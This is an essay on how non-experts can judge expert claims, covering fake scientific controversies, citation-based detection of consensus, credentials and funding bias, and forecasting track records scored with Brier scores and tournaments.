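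News coverage misled people about the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital, suggested at a press conference that the vaccine might cause autism. His team had studied 12 children, and the parents of eight said their child's behaviour began to change within two weeks of the injection. This is very weak evidence, because children usually have the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice autism. The team wrote in their paper that they "did not prove an association". Many journalists nevertheless presented this as a dispute between two comparable sides, and vaccination rates fell.

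Coverage of cold fusion was useful because it reported what happened when other laboratories tried the experiment, while coverage of MMR gave a speculation and its denial similar weight. Readers can therefore learn more from what independent research groups found than from how much space each side gets.

Weinel proposes four tests for telling a genuine scientific controversy from a counterfeit one. The claim must be meant to fit with the rest of science, the person making it must have relevant expertise, some research must support it, and experts must still be arguing about it. In his view, a controversy that fails even one test is counterfeit. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and telling the press. The resulting row might fill the newspapers, but it would fail the tests. The MMR controversy fails the research test, and Weber's campaign fails because experts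 had stopped arguing.

The test of expertise is the least convincing. In 2008 Weinel classified the AZT controversy as counterfeit because Mbeki, who started it, had no relevant expertise. But a politician who knows no science could still draw attention to a real dispute. The state of the literature is much better evidence, and Weinel's thesis puts it first. He concedes that his examples are extreme cases, which he judged after they were over.

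A dispute kept going by industry money could pass all four tests. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, the tobacco industry paid for publishable but biased research, which prolonged the argument over smoking and cancer in the journals for decades. Qualified scientists did this research and other scientists had to answer it, so an outsider would have needed to find out who was paying.

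### Consensus in citation networks

Reading a whole literature takes time and some knowledge of the subject. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman therefore introduced a way to detect consensus without reading the papers. Their method relies on scientists mostly citing work they agree with. In a divided field, papers tend to cite others from the same camp, and the camps merge as the field comes to agree.

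The method starts with a database search for papers on the question. A computer links each paper to those it cites, sorts the papers into groups that mostly cite one another, and calculates a score called modularity, which is the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected if the same papers were linked at random. Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. Random linking would put half the links inside the camps, so if the real share is 90%, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the real share falls to 55%, modularity falls to 0.05. The researchers repeat the calculation for successive periods and adjust it for the growing number of papers. They interpret a score that falls and then stays low as consensus.

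In 2013, during a US Supreme Court case on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said there was "considerable disagreement" among sociologists about how children of same-sex couples fare. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) applied the method to 19,430 publications and found that modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell steeply over the next decade and then stayed low. If the analysis is right, the disagreement had ended more than ten years before Scalia mentioned it.

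The score did not show what the researchers had agreed on, so Adams and Light read the most-cited papers from several periods. They found that recent ones overwhelmingly reported no differences between these children and others. Their search had also picked up a lot of irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins. They therefore repeated the analysis on smaller sets of papers, the smallest with 523, starting from the references in court briefs and a medical statement on the question. The pattern was the same, although consensus seemed to arrive later.

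Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, questioned the assumption about citations because scientists also cite papers to criticise them. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which they had designed their method to avoid. Software may now be able to do this sorting without experts. The system in *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) labels citations as adoption or critique, though its users would have to trust the labels.

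Modularity can also fall for other reasons. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, studied a related kind of network, which links papers that later authors cite together. They found that modularity falls when separate communities combine to form or transform a field, as in superstring theory in the mid-1980s. Researchers who start to draw on the same literature may still disagree about what it shows. The method is most useful as a supplement to reading, especially when a literature is too large for anyone to read in full.

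### Which field owns the question

A listener who asks whether experts still disagree also has to decide which experts count. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for judging a question outside one's own field. Neil Levy extends the criticism to non-experts.

Trespassing is easy to miss because the speaker really is an expert in something. Fleischmann, an electrochemist, was well qualified to build the jar and measure its heat, but whether the heat came from fusion was also a question for nuclear physicists. Wakefield specialised in diseases of the adult gut, though Weinel accepts that Wakefield had probably learned enough from the children's specialists on his team to discuss their patients. But whether a vaccine causes autism is mainly a question for epidemiologists, who compare large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

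These cases suggest that non-experts can find the right field by asking what evidence would settle the question and who knows how to collect it. Those people may include some without degrees, such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers, and will often come from more than one field. Experts from a neighbouring field may have little advantage over other educated people, as the specialists' marks in Collins's 2015 test suggested.

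The part of a question that is about values belongs to no field of expertise. It falls within what Collins and colleagues call the political phase of a decision, in which experts have no more authority than other citizens. On this view, governments may reject expert advice, but they must not misrepresent what the experts think or how much they agree.

This explains what was wrong with Mbeki's speech. If he had said he did not want South Africa to depend on foreign drug companies, or would rather spend the money on something else, Weinel's analysis would give no grounds for criticising him, though voters could have argued with him. The government had given such a reason in 1998, when it shelved the plan because of the cost. Mbeki instead appealed to a scientific controversy, and so justified a political choice with a false factual claim.

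Campaigners can do the same. In the 1990s they stopped the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, from being sunk in the Atlantic. Collins and colleagues say that everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological damage than disposal on land. Some opponents may simply have felt that people should not dump things in the ocean, which is a legitimate reason, but one that doesn't depend on evidence about fish and pollution.

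The two parts are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Even the statement that AZT's benefits outweigh its risks is partly a value judgement, because it weighs infections prevented in many children against possible harm to a few. The South African scientists whom Weinel interviewed consistently put the collective good first, and openly accepted that preventive treatment might in rare cases kill a child. Parents might weigh this differently. AZT's benefits were so large that this difference hardly mattered, but in closer cases a listener should ask experts for the size of each risk and benefit as well as their verdict.

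The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is clearly live, since both have relevant expertise and scientists are still arguing about the danger. But only part of it is technical. Even if a listener accepted Hinton's figure of 10% to 20%, how much people should give up to reduce the risk would still be a question of values.

### When the consensus is wrong

The main weakness of this check is that what experts agree on today may be false. In the 1920s the geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Geologists then believed that such features form gradually, and an account quoted in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* describes him as the laughingstock of his profession for decades. Anyone who checked the state of the field then would have concluded he was wrong. Geologists later accepted the flood, and in 1979 the Geological Society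 of America gave Bretz its highest award.

Famous reversals are a poor guide to how often a consensus fails, because people remember them for being unusual. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* provides a small test by revisiting a 1995 article on dozens of possible links between diseases and their causes. The article had presented 11 of these links as causal, including the one between smoking and lung cancer, and in 2021 the researchers judged that all 11 still were. These were among the best-established findings in the field, so we can't infer much from this result about newer or weaker agreement.

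Agreement is also worth less when experts have not looked at the evidence. Physicists who had not read Weber's 1996 paper could not have noticed if it had been right. The agreement on AZT was much stronger evidence because it rested on trials and repeated reviews.

Weinel accepts that a claim he calls counterfeit may turn out to be true. He and Collins answer that governments often have to act long before scientists can be sure, and should use the best judgement available at the time. Waiting can also do harm. In the late 1990s, about 70,000 South African babies a year were catching HIV from their mothers. Weinel estimates that a national programme would have halved this number, preventing about 105,000 infections over three years.

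The argument applies to policy, and scientists remain free to pursue unpopular ideas. Weinel, for example, supported further research into MMR and autism but held that the British government was right to keep using the vaccine. Similarly, a patient who has to choose a treatment this week can reasonably follow the current consensus, even knowing that researchers may one day overturn it.

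## Checking credentials, experience and interests

When experts still disagree, a listener can look at what they have studied, what they have done and who pays them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) sets out a detailed procedure for this in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She wants to answer the complaint that voters cannot judge policies based on science they do not understand. She argues that voters can judge the scientists instead, and that they need only a high-school education and access to the web to do so.

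### Anderson's procedure

Anderson first ranks speakers by their expertise on the question. Her ladder runs from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science
3. scientists with a PhD in another field
4. scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics
5. scientists with a PhD in the field
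6. scientists who regularly publish research in the field
7. scientists whose findings other experts build on, as citations and major grants show
8. leaders of the field, who have won major prizes or belong to bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences

The more expertise people have, the more weight their word should carry, and that weight should rise most steeply among those who do research in the field. On a highly technical subject such as climate science, a PhD in another field counts for little.

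She then looks for signs of dishonesty. These include money from somebody with a stake in the answer, past plagiarism or faked data, and quotations taken out of context. Repeatedly misrepresenting opponents or falsely accusing them of lying also counts against a speaker.

Her third test is whether speakers answer to other researchers, which she calls epistemic responsibility. People fail it by hiding their data or methods, avoiding peer review, or going to the press before making their case to experts. They also fail by promoting theories the public knows are baseless, such as the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, or by choosing to associate with people who do.

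Another way to fail this test is to repeat a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. But if the denier had replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could not have faulted him for ignoring the refutation. The test therefore identifies only people who make no effort to respond.

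Finally, Anderson asks whether the trustworthy experts agree, judging by literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. If they do, laypeople should accept the consensus despite a few dissenters; otherwise, they should suspend judgement.

To show that all this is easy, she tried it on climate change, using only the first few results of a Google search for "global warming" and the prominent links from them. Through Wikipedia, she found a review of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She also found a survey there in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

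The other side had the Oregon Petition, with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* had taken a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a PhD in climate science. It found one active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign.

Anderson also compared how the two sides dealt with criticism. In 2003 critics attacked a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years, known as the hockey stick because of its sharp recent rise. The National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work with better data. The critics kept alleging fraud despite the investigation and the corrections.

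The demonstration shows that the information was easy to find in this case. It is weaker evidence that most people could use it, because the searcher was a professional philosopher who had just written the criteria. Anderson cites a 2010 poll in which only half of Americans thought most scientists believed that global warming was occurring. She blames this on misleading news coverage, political segregation and people's tendency to trust experts who share their values, not on a lack of ability.

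### Where the procedure gets difficult

Some philosophers think Anderson underestimates the task. Few high schools teach people to recognise plagiarism or invented data, or to find out whether a scientist has shared data. Reviewing a literature requires knowing which journals matter. Anderson also doesn't say how many experts must agree for there to be a consensus.

A dispute in Ghana in 2015 illustrates the problem. The country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of Ebola vaccines in the town of Hohoe. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one was unsafe and worried particularly about including children. Parliament suspended the trials and let them go ahead five months later, but by then they had lost momentum and never took place.

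Anderson's ladder would have been hard to use here because it ranks individuals, while the public was hearing from institutions. The Authority was responsible for regulating trials, but the Academy also had members who understood them. Many Ghanaians got their news from local radio rather than the web, and there was a rumour that the trials were meant to spread Ebola.

Anderson could reply that she only claimed to help people with web access, and that people should suspend judgement when experts are divided. Suspending judgement is reasonable for a newspaper reader, but people whom researchers had asked to volunteer would have had to say yes or no. The procedure works best on public controversies that scientists have already settled, and much less well on new questions that little has been written about.

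One proposed remedy is for experts and science journalists to tell the public about an expert's qualifications and funding, where the research appeared and whether other scientists agree. Dishonest experts could supply false information, but it is much easier to check a specific claim, for example by asking a university whether it awarded a degree, than to search for the information from scratch.

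### What a credential certifies

Goldman treats a degree or licence as a record of other experts' approval. The people who award it believe the holder has mastered what they consider the field's fundamental methods and basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field it comes from. A diploma in astrology, for example, may accurately record years of study without giving anyone a reason to believe a horoscope.

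Credentials also do not carry over to other fields, as the case of Martin Fleischmann showed. The Oregon Petition came with a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and a leader in the physics of solids. On climate, though, Anderson would place him among scientists with a PhD in another field.

Robert Malone's case is harder. He did early research on getting mRNA into cells in the late 1980s and later became a prominent critic of the COVID-19 vaccines that use mRNA. His background is clearly relevant to how these vaccines work, but how often they harm people is mainly a question for epidemiologists, as with MMR. A listener who checked only for real credentials would find that both Malone and the scientists who disagreed with him had them.

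Credentials are also no help in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, who both stand at the top of Anderson's ladder.

#### Status and accuracy

Even within a field, the best-qualified people may not give the most accurate answers. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this on 123 experts in areas such as medicine, ecology and animal health. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 people, ranging from relative novices to highly qualified specialists with decades of experience.

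Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their subject. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating from their peers. Participants then answered five to ten questions, drawn from sources such as unpublished results and regulators' databases, discussed their estimates as a group, and answered again in private.

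The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This was true even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for only about a minute.

But status was a poor guide to accuracy. No correlation between the two was statistically significant, and for the final answers the correlations ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the opposite direction. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them.

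This goes slightly too far. The correlations averaged about 0.2 in the expected direction in both rounds of questions, and the groups were too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none. The organisers had also chosen all the participants for relevant training and experience, so the study gives no reason to prefer a layperson to an ecologist on a question about frogs. The researchers note that experts generally beat laypeople in their own field. So credentials can help a listener find the right group of people, but are much less useful for choosing between its members.

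Some doubts about expertise apply to a whole profession. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, despite the profession's emphasis on credentials. If Dawes is right, a patient choosing between two therapists would learn little from knowing which had the higher degree.

Some experts have test results as well as qualifications, but courts do not always hear about the results. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian case. Only three of them, a biologist, a fingerprint examiner and a bloodstain analyst, gave any information about how well they could do the work. Passing a test also does not guarantee accurate work. The bloodstain analyst had passed a practical assessment but, after classifying stains on the witness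 stand, conceded that some of the earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

### Experience without credentials

Anderson's ranking would put the Cumbrian sheep farmers at the bottom, despite their knowledge of sheep and pasture. She recognises that laypeople often have knowledge that matters to scientific questions, but her ranking leaves it out. To take such people into account, a listener has to look at their experience instead.

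The AIDS activists of the protest group ACT UP are another well-known case. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, says they generally had no scientific training but became scientific experts. Hicks adds that gay communities often knew things about living with HIV that health officials did not.

An outsider has to check claims from personal experience and claims to technical knowledge differently. Someone who has lived with HIV can report what it is like to take a drug every day, and no scientist needs to confirm it. But an activist who claims to understand how researchers should design a trial is claiming knowledge that scientists also have, so the best evidence is whether scientists who deal with the activist take the suggestions seriously. Hicks thinks this kind of expertise takes a lot of organisation and hard work, and is usually very narrow.

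Hicks also argues that health authorities in the AIDS crisis were competent but not trustworthy, because they did not respond to the activists' concerns. That failure is a good reason to doubt that officials had asked the right questions, but a weaker reason to doubt their answers, since an official who ignores patients may still be right about what a drug does.

People can be closely involved in something without having relevant experience of it. The parents in Andrew Wakefield's study of the MMR vaccine were well placed to say when their children's behaviour had changed. But they could not tell what had caused the change, because they could not see how the same child would have developed without the vaccine. A hill farmer, by contrast, sees year after year where the sheep graze and how well they do there.

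To judge someone's experience, a listener can ask what the person has seen or done, how many times, and how they would have found out if they were wrong. The last question applies to professionals too. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters learn from experience because they find out within days whether they were right. Someone who has spent thirty years in a job without such feedback may have gained more confidence than skill.

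The listener should also try to ask these questions just as strictly of people they agree with. In an experiment reported in *When research is me-search*, people read about a researcher who studied veganism and either was or was not personally affected by it. Readers who liked veganism trusted the researcher more if the topic was personal, while those who disliked it trusted the researcher less. Both groups saw the same personal connection, so they were probably responding to their own attitudes as much as to the researcher's competence.

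### Who pays for the research

An expert's financial interests are often among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman thinks it is reasonable for a listener with nothing else to go on to trust an expert who shows no sign of bias more than one who is clearly biased.

But evidence of bias is not evidence that the expert is wrong. Suppose a company's witness would deny that a chemical causes cancer whether or not it does. A juror then learns nothing about the chemical from the denial, and should ignore it rather than conclude that the chemical is dangerous.

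Most experts with interests fall well short of this extreme. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Later research has found the same pattern, though usually a less dramatic one. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined results from 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that rate, if 60 out of 100 other studies were favourable, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. If both groups studied equally good products,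 about 60 of those 80 would have been favourable without the sponsorship.

The review covered papers published up to early 2015, but more recent figures are similar. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a *BMJ* study of 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Of the industry-sponsored analyses, 78.7% put the cost of an extra year of healthy life below $50,000, a common threshold for good value, compared with 65.4% of the others.

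*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with both industry and other funding.

Companies probably get better results partly because they pay for studies of their most promising drugs, but the evidence on statins, which lower cholesterol, suggests that this cannot explain the whole difference. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study found the company's own statin to be good value compared with the alternatives, including rival companies' statins. Differences in price or in the patients studied might reconcile some of these findings, but it is unlikely that every company had the best-value drug.

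Outsiders would struggle to find this bias by reading the studies. Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). Some of the bias may come from the choice of question. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* found that industry-sponsored studies were 2.56 times as likely to compare treatments only on cost, which assumes that the treatments work equally well.

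Some of the bias from company funding also enters when researchers interpret their results. In Cochrane's review, conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies. A reader who relies on a company-sponsored study should therefore give more weight to its results than to its conclusions.

A result that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves extra weight. If only 5% of company-funded reports on cancer drugs were unfavourable, a company-funded report that criticises the company's drug is unlikely to result from funding bias.

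### Whether disclosure helps

Journals usually require researchers to declare their interests so that readers can allow for them, but it is hard to know how much to allow. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who argues that disclosure leaves people guessing whether an interest has affected a doctor's actions, and that only highly specialised experts can easily recognise a biased opinion.

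Advisers with conflicts of interest often give worse advice. *The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving* cites experiments in which advisers chose whether to recommend the option that was better for the client or the one that paid the adviser more. In one experiment, about 80% gave the worse advice, and in another at least a third did.

Disclosure may make this worse in two ways. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that being honest about their interest frees them to pursue it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect by asking volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. These advisers suggested even higher values when they had to disclose how they were paid, and the volunteers did not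 lower their guesses enough to compensate.

Such findings led the editors of a medical journal to ask in a 2012 editorial, *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, whether the standard policy of disclosure was backfiring. The effect of disclosure depends on how listeners react, which varies. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, experiments have found that people who learn that industry paid for research rate it as lower in quality and trust the researchers less.

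Patients may be more forgiving of their own doctors. *'You feel like you've been duped'* describes an American study in which patients received letters about their doctors' financial interests. Their trust did not change overall, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

The same article reports experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues, mostly about financial advice. People trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict of interest, even when the advice was good and the adviser's interests matched the client's. In a medical example, people trusted a doctor more after a disclosure, but this doctor had advised against a test that would have earned a fee. The added trust makes sense because the advice went against the doctor's interest, but it makes much less sense to lose trust in an adviser who would profit only from giving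 good advice.

Listeners should therefore ask which answer would benefit the adviser, not just whether the adviser has a conflict of interest. If the advice matches that answer, it is safer to get a second opinion from someone who wouldn't benefit from it than to guess how much to discount the first opinion.

### When both sides or the whole field have interests

Goldman notes that rival experts often both have interests that damage their credibility. If those interests are about equally strong, they give the listener reason to be careful but no reason to prefer either side. It is usually hard to tell whether they are equal, because there is no common scale for comparing a consulting fee with a reputation built on a theory.

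People without company money can also have reasons to exaggerate. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on whether statins prevent the build-up of fat in the arteries. The studies without industry money found larger effects, possibly because academic researchers need striking results to publish, while a company loses money if it develops a drug that later fails in people. The company-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28).

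Many interests are never disclosed. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* looked at 500 studies of meat and health. For 99 of them, the researchers could not determine whether there was a link to the meat industry. Of the 63 that declared funding from the industry, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest. Someone who trusted every study without a declared conflict would have trusted at least 30 that the industry had funded.

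The problem is worst when nearly everyone in a field has similar interests, because a second opinion then comes from someone with the same bias. In 2012, nearly 70% of the task force revising the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses had financial ties to drug companies, as did everyone responsible for the section on sleep disorders.

Similar ties are common among the people who write treatment guidelines for doctors. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 43 had at least one author with a conflict of interest. Only one guideline disclosed any. Rules against such conflicts do not always work. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, 41 organisations said they required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts,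 but 25 of them had published a guideline by a committee in which most members had ties to companies.

It is less clear how much these ties change the advice. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a treatment when there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent. Companies also have good reason to hire leading specialists, so a patient who ignored every doctor with industry ties might miss out on some of the most knowledgeable ones.

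Factors other than money can also bias a field. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding, and fields that overlook evidence because they exclude people with certain points of view. Outsiders will find it hard to detect either problem, or to judge whether a rival field is right when it alleges one.

Field-wide bias also weakens Anderson's test of responsibility. She counts it against dissenters when they don't publish in peer-reviewed journals. But if the reviewers shared a bias, they might reject sound criticism and make the critics look irresponsible. Cranks also complain of biased reviewers, so the complaint alone doesn't show that a critic is sound. A listener can get some help by comparing experts with opposing interests. For example, drug companies gain when a treatment looks good value, while health insurers gain by refusing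 to pay for treatments that are poor value. If researchers working for both reach the same conclusion, a shared financial interest is unlikely to be the reason.

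## Checking track records

A track record compares an expert's past answers with what turned out to be true, so it is more direct evidence than credentials or funding of whether the expert is likely to be right. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, and Burgman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

Goldman relies on claims that only experts can assess at first but that anyone can check later, such as the prediction of an eclipse. Someone can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, but many of the questions experts face have far more possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless that would have failed. Success at such tasks is very unlikely to be luck.

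A few proven experts can also help a novice judge others. Goldman argues that the people they train or vouch for probably have similar knowledge. This is weaker evidence than a person's own track record, since experts' ratings of one another barely predicted accuracy in Burgman's workshops.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out experts' track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses.

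### Compiling a record

A listener who does have time needs claims that are specific enough to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. When a predicted event doesn't happen, forecasters can also say that it almost did or that it eventually will. A usable claim states what will happen and by when, and preferably how likely it is.

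Before checking any such claims, the listener should list all of them from a fixed source, for example everything an economist published in one newspaper over five years. Otherwise the list will include too many famous successes and too few failures. People may remember that an economist predicted a crash and forget that the same economist had predicted one every year.

Famous successes are also misleading when many people make predictions. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so about one person will. If newspapers then interview only that person, readers will see a perfect record produced entirely by luck.

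Finally, the listener should compare the record with what a simple rule would have achieved. Suppose a country has a recession about one year in ten. Anyone who predicts "no recession" every year will be right about 90% of the time without knowing any economics, so an economist who is right 85% of the time has not yet shown any skill.

### How many answers it takes

Even a carefully compiled record may be too short. Suppose one expert is right 70% of the time and another 60%. To tell them apart reliably, a listener needs about 356 resolved claims from each. With that many, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two experts who are equally good. The calculation is:

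n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

Few listeners will ever have that many claims to check. After 20 claims each, the better expert will on average have 14 right and the worse one 12. But chance typically shifts this gap by about three claims in either direction, so the worse expert will tie or lead about three times in ten.

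A patient or a voter who has to trust somebody can decide with less certainty. Picking whichever expert is ahead after 20 claims each, and tossing a coin if they are tied, would identify the better one about three times in four. After 100 claims each, the worse expert would tie or lead only about 8% of the time. Big differences take far fewer claims to detect, about 32 each when one expert is right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

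These figures assume that both experts answered equally hard questions and that the answers do not depend on one another. If 20 forecasts all depend on whether a war breaks out, a listener learns little more from them than from one forecast.

### Scoring probabilities

Careful experts often give probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right. A listener can instead check calibration, the match between an expert's stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

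Calibration is not enough. In an invented example, three economists forecast whether each of ten countries will have a recession next year, and five of the countries do.

| Economist | Forecasts | Recessions that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten countries | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five countries, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
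| Carla | 100% for Ben's first five, 0% for the others | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.20 |

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and lower is better. Ben was off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

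Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts don't help identify which countries are at risk. Carla picked the same countries as Ben but scored worse because she was overconfident.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. An expert who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming the event is certain.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

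The best-known study of experts' track records is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who summarises it in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Between 1984 and 2003, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. They included government officials, professors and journalists, with views from Marxist to libertarian. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts typically rated the chances of three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

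The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Those with the highest profile in the news, whom the public mostly hears from, tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas. The hedgehogs did worse, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

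It is unfair to the experts to cite the study, as people often do, as proof that they are no better than random guessing. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins describes the economist Bryan Caplan's reply that hard questions with a few fixed answers make guessing look good. Forecasters couldn't choose absurd answers, such as the economy growing by a million per cent, so the experts got no credit for ruling them out. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the uninformed public, did very badly on the same kind of task. It is harder to excuse the experts for doing worse than simple extrapolation, which anyone can do.

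Tetlock and colleagues add that the study did little to encourage the experts to do their best work. The experts did not compete publicly, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

A later tournament gave forecasters more reason to try. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five teams forecast events such as clashes in the East China Sea. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions that could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. In the first two years, 86.2% of the daily forecasts produced by its best methods of combining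 the volunteers' forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

The most important question for anyone who relies on track records is whether good forecasters stay good. Each year the project put its top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". They did not fall back towards the average, although some experts whom the researchers consulted had expected them to. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had reflected only luck, about 2% would have.

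Working in elite teams may explain part of this success. The project found that people forecast about 10% better in teams or prediction markets than alone, and Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. Top forecasters also don't always win. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecaster" team's.

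The tournament also showed that forecasters can improve. Brief training in probability raised accuracy by about 10%, and the project's volunteers were hardly more overconfident than weather forecasters. Tetlock thinks even hedgehogs become more cautious when they know someone will soon compare their accuracy with their rivals'. If so, a public record is useful to listeners even before it is long enough to rank anyone.

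### Test questions with known answers

Predictions can take years to resolve. Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, developed a faster approach called the classical model, in which experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon find out. Engineers, volcanologists and health agencies have used it to estimate risks they could not measure directly.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the model works. For each question, experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. One test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533.

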